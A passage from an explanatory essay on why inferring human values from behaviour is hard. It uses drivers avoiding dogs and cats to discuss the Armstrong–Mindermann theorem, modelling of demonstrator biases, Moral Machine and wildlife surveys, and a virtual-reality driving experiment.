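The trick in the bottom row also works on sensible descriptions. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function R the way p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose our driver is in fact fond of dogs and occasionally fails to see one. The same behaviour fits equally well with a driver who wants dogs dead but systematically acts against that wish, and so brakes for every dog they see.

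Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues that also rules out building a car that does tolerably well whatever its passengers want. A car's regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. However the car behaves, its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible on some reward function that the humans' behaviour hasn't excluded.

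### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The usual answer to puzzles like this is Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists manage by preferring the simple ones. Someone who hates dogs but always brakes for them sounds more complicated than someone who likes dogs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity in the standard way, by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

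1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy π by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than π itself.
2. Each pair in the table consists of a program for π plus a few short instructions, such as "return 1 if this is the action π takes, and otherwise 0".
3. The pairs in the table are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.

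They argue that a believable account of a person is much longer. One example is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to sway people's judgments. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to include the size of the effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias. People from different cultures disagree about this, and the same person can change their mind about it after hearing an argument.

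This last part is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account of a person, so nobody can prove how long one has to be. But the example of the reversed driver doesn't depend on it. Changing "pick the highest" to "pick the lowest" and flipping the sign of the reward takes very little code, so even if the true account of a person were among the shortest, the reversed version would be about as short.

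The argument's weak point is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account of a given driver is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. They also try other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude the top row of the table, and requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it's easy to build new absurd pairs that split the complexity about evenly.

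Yet people constantly infer each other's aims, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody could deduce from observing behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare these to the labels on training data. One of their examples is the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other normative assumptions settle conflicts, such as a rule that moral values outrank matters of taste, or specify which motives a person would rather be without. The assumption that a driver looking at a phone has not decided to risk the dog would also be normative, but it seems so obvious that a programmer might build it into a system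 without noticing.

### How worried to be

The theorem depends on allowing any planner, including ones no psychologist would entertain. It is fair to take the secret dog-hater about as seriously as the possibility that the world began five minutes ago. If we add only the assumption that people do better at getting what they want than they would by acting at random, we rule out the driver who hates everything they do and the driver who wants nothing. We are still left with the perfectly rational driver, who wanted everything they did. We are also left with many believable drivers who differ in how much of their behaviour was a mistake, and the disagreement that matters in practice is among them.

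The theorem does not limit prediction either. Every fitting pair yields the same policy, so a system that only has to predict or copy what drivers do never needs to choose between them. The choice matters when someone wants a car to do what drivers were trying to do. Removing drivers' mistakes requires knowing which actions were mistakes, and the fitting pairs differ on that.

Asking people what they value doesn't remove the ambiguity, because speech is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes everything the driver would say in an interview. A dog-hater whose planner reverses every preference will also say "I love dogs". To learn anything from the answer, we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is one of the safest assumptions we could make, but we can't derive it from the transcript.

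Looking inside the person helps somewhat. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She might want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that his hand is even better. These aims are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure Alice follows, and it estimated her chances from the cards before calling, we would say that she wants the money. But we would still be assuming that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Similarly, an eye-tracker might show that a driver was looking at the phone, but we would still have to assume that a person who isn't looking at a dog doesn't know about it.

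I think the theorem shows that we can't infer values from behaviour without making assumptions, but it doesn't show that inference is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann say this too, and hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. How much damage a slightly wrong assumption does is a separate question, and ordinary examples are enough to show that damage.

### A black cat at night

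Imagine drivers who care equally about cats and dogs. They avoid 95 per cent of the cats and 95 per cent of the dogs they see, but none of the animals they don't see. They see 95 per cent of the dogs that run out by day, but only 55 per cent of the black cats that run out at night.

The records will show the drivers avoiding about 90 per cent of the dogs (0.95 × 0.95) and about 52 per cent of the cats (0.55 × 0.95). An analyst who applies the logit model to these rates and ignores perception will calculate log odds of about 2.2 for the dogs and 0.1 for the cats. The true log odds, for animals the drivers had seen, are 2.9 for both.

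With a noise scale of 1, these log odds are the value of sparing the animal minus the disutility of swerving or braking. If that disutility is 3, the analyst puts a dog at 5.2 and a cat at 3.1, although the drivers value each at 5.9. Even with a large, carefully collected dataset, the analyst will wrongly report that people care substantially less about cats than about dogs.

All of these drivers produce the same 52 per cent, however many nights the analyst records:

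| Black cats seen | Avoided once seen | Log odds once seen |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 95% | 2.9 |
| 53% | 99% | 4.2 |

If drivers' only error is failing to see animals, the table sets a lower limit on their concern for cats. They must have seen at least 52 per cent of the cats, and the log odds can't be below 0.1. Ignoring perception therefore gives the lowest concern consistent with the records. There is no upper limit, so drivers might even care more about cats than about dogs.

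A record of how drivers respond to black cats by day would help. If drivers see 95 per cent of those cats, they will avoid 90 per cent of them, the same rates as for dogs. An analyst who assumes that a cat is worth as much to a driver at night as by day can then attribute the fall to 52 per cent to the dark. Economists used a similar assumption to identify mistaken bets, namely that a dollar is worth the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. The assumption about cats is normative, though very mild. The analyst should worry more about whether swerving also becomes more dangerous at night, when it is harder to see what is in the other lane.

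A car trained by behavioural cloning learns the drivers' 52 per cent avoidance rate for black cats, even if its cameras detect every one. If it always takes the most probable action, it will avoid every cat. Had the nights been slightly darker, so that drivers with the same values saw 50 per cent of the cats, the avoidance rate would have been 47.5 per cent and the car would run over all of them.

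### Wrong models of the demonstrator

Steinhardt and Evans have catalogued ways in which an observer's model of a person can be wrong. The most common is crediting people with information they did not have, as in the night cat example. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. Observers can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. If we assume a driver could have braked within half a second, when it takes a second and a half to get a foot to the pedal, we will infer that the driver preferred not to brake.

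In another example, the error lies in planning. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last. One statistical model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, and another allows that she may give too much weight to the present. After six days of delay, the first model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, that probability returns to roughly its starting value, because the model can fit the whole sequence only by treating Alice as extremely erratic. The second model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

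A bad model of a person may still predict their behaviour well, as Steinhardt and Evans explain. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boredom is right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the correct goal but a small error about how the person pursues it might do worse. In the black cat example, the models can't be told apart by their predictions at all, since every row of the table predicts the same avoidance rate.

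In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that the usual method of inferring values from behaviour still works if it assumes the wrong noise scale, which only rescales the answer, but can fail if it assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong consequences of actions.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured by simulation how much misunderstanding a person's biases harms reward inference. They simulated people because a real person's reward function isn't available to check the answer against. They built planners, each with one bias, such as being short-sighted, over-optimistic or too confident of controlling chance events, and then tried to recover the reward from what the planners did. When the observer wrongly treated a biased planner as rational with some noise, the results were often very poor, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour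 and kept its initial beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted planner settles for a small reward nearby because it never considers the larger one further away, and the observer concludes that it prefers the small one.

Their other main finding, which is more surprising, is that a biased person often revealed more than a rational one when the observer had the right model of the bias. In small random environments, every bias they tried except one modelled on loss aversion had this effect at some strength. They also tested a simulated driver merging into traffic, where the observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake the car in front if speed mattered enough, and otherwise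 merged normally. Watching that driver reduced the observer's uncertainty from four equally likely candidates to the equivalent of two.

Random errors can reveal how strong a preference is. A driver who always brakes for dogs shows that a dog matters more to them than avoiding a hard stop, but not whether it matters slightly more or a thousand times more. If the driver sometimes errs, and errs less often when more is at stake, the size of the difference can be inferred from the error rate. This doesn't work when the errors are unrelated to the stakes. A driver who is reading a message will miss a dog and a child alike, so those errors aren't evidence of how much either one matters to the driver.

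Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, an observer who got the type of bias right but its strength wrong still got much better results than one who assumed noisy rationality. The black cat example shows why this is plausible. If an analyst knows that drivers miss cats, but thinks they see 60 per cent of them when the truth is 55, the analyst will calculate log odds of 1.9. That is well short of the true 2.9, but much closer than the 0.1 that comes from assuming noisy rationality.

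### What weaker assumptions buy

Since some assumption is unavoidable, recent work has looked for assumptions weak enough to believe but strong enough to be useful. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly, with no model of the errors themselves. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can narrow towards the reward functions that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes near the ideal, provided that the demonstrators' failings are varied enough to rule out each wrong reward function.

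However, someone has to supply the limits, and they have to be true. For the night drivers, we would have to state in advance how far their driving falls short of what they would want, which is most of what we were trying to find out. Too strict a limit rules out the correct reward function, so a generous one is safer, but it leaves many candidates. Some useless reward functions always remain, including one that gives the same reward to everything and so makes any behaviour optimal. Still, a limit on how far the drivers fall short is easier to defend than a complete theory of how they perceive cats.

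Another approach is to assume that the demonstrators chose well and that the records may be incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset leaves blood pressure out. In an ordinary analysis, B would look like the better treatment and the doctors would seem to get it wrong a quarter of the time, although every decision was correct. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. This doesn't recover the missing facts, but a large figure is a warning that the dataset may have left out something important.

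Benac and colleagues treat a departure from the ideal as a sign of hidden knowledge. That is right for the driver who didn't brake for a dog because a lorry was close behind, but it would wrongly credit the driver on the phone with a good reason that the cameras missed. Kim and colleagues treat a departure as a shortfall, and the records fit either reading. In a related case, Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two rival accounts of the noise in the logit model, hidden influences and a taste for variety, produce identical data under the standard assumptions.

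Drivers also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what works. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from bad choices eventually shrinks to zero, it can discover which action is best, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee discovering how much better that action is. This is a serious loss for moral weights, which describe how much things matter. The observer can recover the size of these differences if the learner instead settles into logit behaviour with a known noise scale. It does so simply by choosing the rewards whose logit probabilities match how often the learner has taken each action so far. But this requires the learner's own estimates to converge on the truth, and there is no particular reason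 to expect that of drivers, who get little feedback about the animals they never noticed.

Observers face limits not only in working out what someone wants, but also in predicting what they will do in unfamiliar conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems, even under assumptions that favour the observer. It assumes that the system is competent and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the setting where it trained, and that the observer can see how well each decision turned out. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

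Two different beliefs about how blood pressure, treatment and disease affect one another fit everything the observer has seen, but they favour different treatments for the new patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean that the AI prefers the second treatment, the observer can tell from the records only that the AI's preference lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give an exact criterion for when an observer can rule out a decision, and it depends partly on how often the new condition already occurred in the records. Recorded driving includes far fewer black cats on unlit roads in the rain than dogs by day, so an observer would have much less evidence for predicting how a trained car would respond to such a cat.

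## What people say drivers and cars should do

Surveys can avoid most of the problems that make driving records hard to interpret, because respondents don't fail to see the cat or need a second and a half to reach the brake. But their answers have other weaknesses, including hypothetical bias, and depend heavily on which options the researcher offers.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind was an online game, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions in it. Each screen showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups came from a cast of 20 characters, including a dog and a cat. To build a question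 about humans and pets, the software of Awad and colleagues went through three steps:

1. Pick a number from one to five.
2. Put that many pets on one side and the same number of humans on the other.
3. Decide at random which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Because the other features of each dilemma varied at random, Awad and colleagues could measure the preference for humans over pets as the share of human groups that players spared minus the share of pet groups. One of the two groups always died, so a difference of d means that players spared the humans in (1 + d)/2 of the cases. This preference was the largest of the nine they measured, followed by the preferences for sparing more lives and for sparing the young. The difference for young people over old people was 0.49, so players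 spared the young about 75 per cent of the time, and they spared humans over pets at least that often. The preferences for law-abiding pedestrians, people of high status, fit people and women, and for pedestrians over passengers, were weaker. For staying on course over swerving, the difference was only 0.06, so players chose to stay on course about 53 per cent of the time.

These figures don't measure moral weights. The humans and pets came in equal numbers, so the answers don't show how many dogs people would give up to save one person. A figure of 75 per cent could come from people who each favour humans three times out of four, or from a population in which three-quarters always save the humans and the rest always save the pets. The ranking also depends partly on the design. Awad and colleagues expect that the preference for humans would have been about half as large if they had mixed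 in questions with pets on both sides or humans on both sides. No question set an animal's life against a hard stop or a few seconds' delay, which is the choice drivers usually face.

Perception seems to affect people's choices even in a game with no time limit. The characters were small icons, and players could click a button to read a description of them. Players who did so showed stronger preferences, which suggests that some of the others misread the icons. As with drivers, such mistakes make every preference look weaker than it is.

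Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested whether fixed weights could explain the answers, using 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their logit model gave each character a weight, added up the weights on each side, and applied penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. It predicted 76 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a neural network. But it failed badly when a person crossing illegally was in the car's path and a pet was crossing legally in the other lane.

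| Person in the car's path | Pet in the other lane | Model: would save the person | Players who saved the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in a stroller | Cat | 43% | 83% |
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 41% | 78% |
| Man | Cat | 31% | 69% |
| Male doctor | Dog | 31% | 69% |
| Old woman | Cat | 31% | 67% |

The model applied the usual penalty for jaywalking, which it had learned from players' choices. But most players disregarded the crossing signal when choosing between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that players were following a rule that humans come first, except that they sometimes favoured the animals when all the humans were criminals. So an analyst who assumes that people add up a fixed value for each creature will misread what they think about animals, even if the data contain no driving errors. The last row also shows how much people disagree, since a third of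 players killed the old woman to save the cat.

Some of the disagreement is regional. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their respondents' answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The players were not a random sample, because they had chosen to visit a website about self-driving cars. About 70 per cent of them were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census by age, sex, income and education, and the strongest preferences barely changed. That is reassuring, but the reweighting assumes that players think like demographically similar people who didn't play.

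### Letting people refuse to choose

Players of the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore a person's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission had created much of the apparent preference for discriminating. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Half had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the first half, 88 per cent saved women over men, while in the second, 98 per cent chose to treat them equally. About 80 per cent of the second half also chose equal treatment for children and old people. Whether to save many people rather than few was the only question on which most of them still took a side.

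In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. One could equally describe the third option as killing children and old people indiscriminately, and fewer people would pick it. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the third option was that the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for gender, fitness and status, but support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

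Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data on animals, which Bigman and Gray had not asked about. After the game, 585,531 players used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured humans over pets, along with more lives, younger lives and legal crossing. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have nudged players towards consistency, but the pattern was the same among those who had moved the relevant slider. The preference for humans over pets therefore looks fairly robust to the wording, unlike the preference for women over men.

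Players' slider answers differed from their choices in the game on one point, status. They tended to save people of higher status in the game, but the most common slider position was equality. A system trained to copy their choices would have learned a bias that many of them rejected when asked directly. They may have been unaware of the bias or may have wanted to look fair.

### Cars for other people

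Two stated preferences can also conflict when both are hypothetical. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of Americans about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people outside. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save just one.

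People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people than to call it moral. In the third survey, people imagined riding with a family member or another companion and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In the fourth, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The programme that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy. People also did not want the government to require such cars. The median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a rule to 21 with it.

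Hypothetical bias can't easily explain this gap, because both answers were hypothetical and nobody had to buy anything. People seem to answer one question as members of the public and the other as customers. It is debatable which answer is closer to their moral weights. Someone who thinks a sacrifice is right but wouldn't buy a car that would make it might be weak-willed, or might sincerely believe that parents may put their own children first. But driving records come from people who are in the car with their families. If their driving favours their passengers as much as their stated buying choices do, a car that copies them will protect its passengers more than they think a car should.

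### From answers to a decision rule

Engineers who would rather use people's stated views than their driving need a way to turn millions of answers into a decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a four-step system from 18 million Moral Machine answers by 1.3 million people. They intended it for cases in which there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

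1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each person. The model describes an outcome x by features such as the number, age and species of the victims, and gives it a score μ(x), a weighted sum of those features. The person prefers x to y with probability Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), where Φ is the running total of a bell curve. With equal scores the probability is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 1 it is 84 per cent.
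3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to predict how the public would rank the available outcomes, and hold a vote among those predicted rankings.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the last step doesn't require choosing a voting rule, even though voting rules often disagree about who has won. Under this model, if outcome a has a higher score than outcome b, swapping the two in any ranking that puts a above b never produces a more likely ranking. So a does at least as well as b under any voting rule that treats all voters and all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions. The car can therefore pick the outcome with the highest score without running an election.

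However, the result concerns votes predicted by the summary model, which may differ from a vote among the actual people. Suppose the summary averages three people's scores for braking hard for a dog and for driving on. Two people favour braking by 0.3 and the third favours driving on by 1.5. The average favours driving on by 0.3, although braking would win a real vote by two to one. The third person may not care more than the others. In this model, someone who favours an option by 0.3 chooses it 62 per cent of the time, and someone who favours it by 1.5 chooses it 93 per cent of the time, so a person who answers carefully gets larger scores than one with the same values who clicks carelessly. For a similar reason, Noothigattu and colleagues warn that people who choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time don't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much.

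One argument for combining many people's views, which Noothigattu and colleagues take from Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, is that individual moral mistakes cancel out. Averaging can cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but it won't remove a prejudice that most people share. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, make the more basic objection that nobody can derive what a car ought to do solely from facts about what people prefer. They add that the Moral Machine left out race, presumably because nobody wants a car that has learned racial prejudice. Leaving it out was itself an ethical decision, which the designers made without consulting the players. The objection applies to a company that treats survey results as sufficient justification for how its cars behave, but not to the use of surveys to find out what drivers value.

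### What drivers say about animals

The Moral Machine's players judged an imaginary car, but other researchers have asked drivers what they themselves do when an animal is in the road. Ramp, Wilson and Croft (2016), in *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife*, report a 2003 survey of 156 people who drove through a national park on the edge of Sydney. Seventy-eight per cent said they had braked to avoid an animal and 49 per cent said they had swerved (people could give both answers). Only nine people said they had done nothing.

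Forty-five per cent of respondents said their decision to avoid an animal would depend on its size. This may not reflect moral weights. A driver might brake for a deer but not for a lizard because the deer matters more to them, or because a deer can come through the windscreen. Most of the animals that die on the park's roads are small birds, and only about 3 per cent are large enough to do much damage to a car. A better question would vary the animal while keeping the danger to the driver the same.

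Drivers were more willing to help animals in ways that inconvenienced them less. On a five-point scale, their willingness to slow down where there were animals averaged 4.5, but their willingness to drive less at dawn and dusk, when animals are most active, averaged 3.3. People who had been in more collisions, or worse ones, were also less likely to call roadkill a very serious problem. Ramp and colleagues suspect that local people become complacent because they learn that hitting a small animal rarely hurts anyone in the car. Alternatively, people who never cared much may drive in a way that hits more animals.

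In the same survey, 83 per cent said they drove more slowly where there were animals. Ramp and colleagues compared this with the speeds of passing traffic, which they had recorded for 143 days at two places in the park. Average speeds were above the limit at most times of day. Vehicles entering the park in the early morning and late evening, when animals were most likely to be on the road, averaged up to 25 kilometres an hour over the limit.

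This is good evidence that traffic in the park did not slow down for wildlife, but weaker evidence that the respondents were lying. The recorders measured all traffic on a road that carries about 3,000 vehicles a day, while the 156 people who filled in a form about wildlife may have been unusually careful drivers. A driver who normally does 100 and slows to 90 in the park can also truthfully report slowing down, despite breaking an 80 limit.

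Leurs and Kirkpatrick (2024), in *Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions in Tasmania*, asked tourists what they expected to do and what they had done. Of those asked to predict, 88 per cent said they would slow down for an animal on the road, but only 68 per cent of those who later reported on their trips said they had slowed down. The gap is suggestive, but only 29 of the 92 tourists who answered on arrival also completed the follow-up survey. Some visitors may never have had the chance to slow down, since only 63 per cent had seen a live wild animal on or near the road. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers had advertised the survey with a picture of a Tasmanian devil.

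Their results on stopping show that people can fail to act out of ignorance. Among departing tourists, 81 per cent had not stopped for injured or dead animals. Most said that the animal was already dead. But a dead marsupial may have a living baby in its pouch, and 95 per cent of respondents knew that many Australian mammals are marsupials. Others said that it wasn't safe to stop or that they didn't know what to do.

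Faunalytics' *Highway-related Wildlife Mortality Study*, a short summary of a survey on roadkill, reports that 96 per cent of people said they took extra care where there might be wildlife, and that 60 per cent had hit an animal. These figures are compatible, because someone who meets 200 animals on the road over a lifetime and avoids each with a probability of 99.5 per cent still has a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one. The survey's ranking of concern for different animals is more useful. Concern was highest for mammals such as deer and foxes, at 96 per cent, followed by turtles at 87, birds at 83 and snakes at 55. This question asked about concern, whereas the Australian question about size asked about avoidance, so the danger to the car is less likely to have affected these answers.

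### Drivers, machines and engineers

Even if what drivers say matched what they do, people might not want a car to behave as a good driver would. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge humans, machines and the designers of machines by the same standard. They gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant judged one of four cases.

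| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman at the switch | 71% | 73% |
| A repair robot at the switch | 71% | 79% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by engineers | 62% | 68% |
| The engineers, for programming it to divert | 63% | 65% |

People judged the repairman and the robot much alike. Bonnefon and colleagues had similarly found that people rated a sacrifice as equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. But approval fell once Chen and Xie mentioned the engineers. The clearest difference was between the robot with no engineers in the story and the engineers, a gap of 13 percentage points on what each should do. The comparison between the repairman and the engineers matters most for imitation learning. That gap was about 8 points on both questions, which is at the edge of what chance could produce in a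 sample of this size.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object to making it a standing policy, or they may object to giving such decisions to machines at all. Engineers also have time to think, unlike a person at the switch. If people do hold engineers to a stricter standard, drivers could still find a car that perfectly copied their values unacceptable, because a company had chosen to build it that way. The experiment doesn't show whether this applies to imitation learning, because Chen and Xie told participants that engineers had programmed the robot but not whether they had written its rules or trained it on data. People might judge a company less harshly for copying its customers than for writing the rule itself.

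## What people do in virtual cars

Driving simulators require people to recognise what is ahead and steer in time, which surveys do not. Because researchers build the road, they also know exactly what each driver faced. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had people choose what to run over, with either four seconds or one second to decide. Each person faced both time limits, so the experiment shows how time pressure affects the values an analyst would infer from their choices.

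### Four seconds or one

Sütfeld and colleagues recruited 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road. A trial went like this:

1. Two obstacles came out of a wall of fog, one in each lane.
2. The participant could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake. A rising tone showed how much time was left.
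3. About 15 metres before impact, the keys stopped working. Just before the collision the picture froze and the screen went black.

The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. The researchers cut the time to decide from four seconds to one by bringing the fog closer and making the car faster. Each person did nine trials at each speed.

The researchers excluded four people, which left 909 trials per speed. One had partly misunderstood the task. The other three did the opposite of what the model predicted in more than half of their trials. They had probably confused the lane they were choosing with the obstacle they were saving, but someone who preferred objects to children would have produced the same data. Excluding these three was sensible, but it relied on an assumption about what people want.

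The main logit model gives each obstacle a value, with small adjustments for the car's starting lane and any general preference for left or right. With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 is the log odds of sparing the boy rather than the man, which 1/(1 + e^−0.64) converts to a 65.5 per cent chance. The model's predictions depend only on differences between values, not their ratios, so these figures don't mean that a boy counts 1.3 times as much as a man.

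In the slow trials, this model correctly predicted 91.6 per cent of the choices it had not been fitted to. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 pairs did slightly worse, at 89.3 per cent. It was fitted to only about six trials per pair, and it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. A much simpler model, with one value each for empty lanes, objects, animals, people and groups, was right on 91.2 per cent. In the first model, the dog had the highest value of any animal, but there was too little data to show that giving animals different values improved the predictions.

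With one second to decide, the same people looked quite different.

| | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the one-value-per-obstacle model predicted | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Hit the only obstacle when the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Range from lowest to highest value | 100% (baseline) | about 50% |
| Lane changes per trial | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Reluctance to leave the starting lane | present | not found |

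In the slow trials, the reluctance to change lanes was 0.47 in log odds, so a driver choosing between two obstacles of equal value would stay in lane about 62 per cent of the time. The reluctance had little effect when one obstacle was a person and the other an animal. The researchers also varied the starting lane so that the reluctance could not be mistaken for a moral weight. Real roads lack this control. If animals mostly appear in the car's own lane and people mostly stand beside it, an analyst could mistake a reluctance to swerve for a low moral weight on animals.

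### How much of the change was error

Sütfeld and colleagues treat collisions with the only obstacle on the road as slips, because nobody gains anything by hitting it. Running out of time doesn't fully explain the slips, since hurried people changed lanes more often. But the researchers could not tell whether errors explained the whole change or whether people's decisions had also become less clear-cut.

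A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that lapses could have produced most of the roughly 50 per cent fall in the range of values. Suppose drivers always mean to spare the obstacle they value more, but end up in the wrong lane 2.8 per cent of the time. The log odds of sparing it are then ln(0.972/0.028), or about 3.5, however much more they value it. With a 12 per cent lapse rate, that limit falls by 44 per cent to ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0.

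Weaker preferences shrink less:

| Log odds without lapses | With 2.8% lapses | With 12% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit (always means to spare it) | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Lapses therefore compress a scale of values most at its ends. This fits the fast trials, where the empty lane at the bottom of the scale and the groups at the top were no longer clearly separated from their neighbours. Lapses also distort ratios. Two preferences with log odds of 4 and 1 have a ratio of four to one, but with 12 per cent lapses the ratio would appear to be about two and a half to one. A larger noise scale would not have changed the ratio.

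The model's accuracy supports the same conclusion. It fell from 91.6 to 80.8 per cent. The rise in lapses alone would have lowered it to about 83.5 per cent, so lapses would account for roughly three-quarters of the fall.

These estimates are rough. Each lapse rate comes from about 100 trials with an empty lane, with around three mistakes in the slow trials and twelve in the fast ones. The full range of values also combines gaps between many pairs, so a ceiling for one pair does not give an exact ceiling for the range. Two obstacles take longer to recognise than one, so lapses may have been more common when both lanes were occupied. If so, they would explain more than these estimates suggest.

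Now imagine training a car on the fast trials. If it reproduced the drivers' frequencies, it would steer into the only obstacle on the road 12 per cent of the time, with a clear lane beside it. A system that inferred values from the same trials, with no allowance for lapses, would conclude that these drivers saw much less difference between people, animals and objects than they had shown with four seconds to decide. It would even credit them with some reluctance to drive over empty road. (Some estimators correct for lapses, but they have to get the lapse rate from somewhere.)

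A car that always took the most probable action would avoid nearly all of this and have trouble only with near ties. When a man and a woman stood in the two lanes, participants hit the man in four of five slow trials but spared him in four of seven fast ones. A policy trained on so few trials would copy whichever choice happened to be more common.

### What else haste changes

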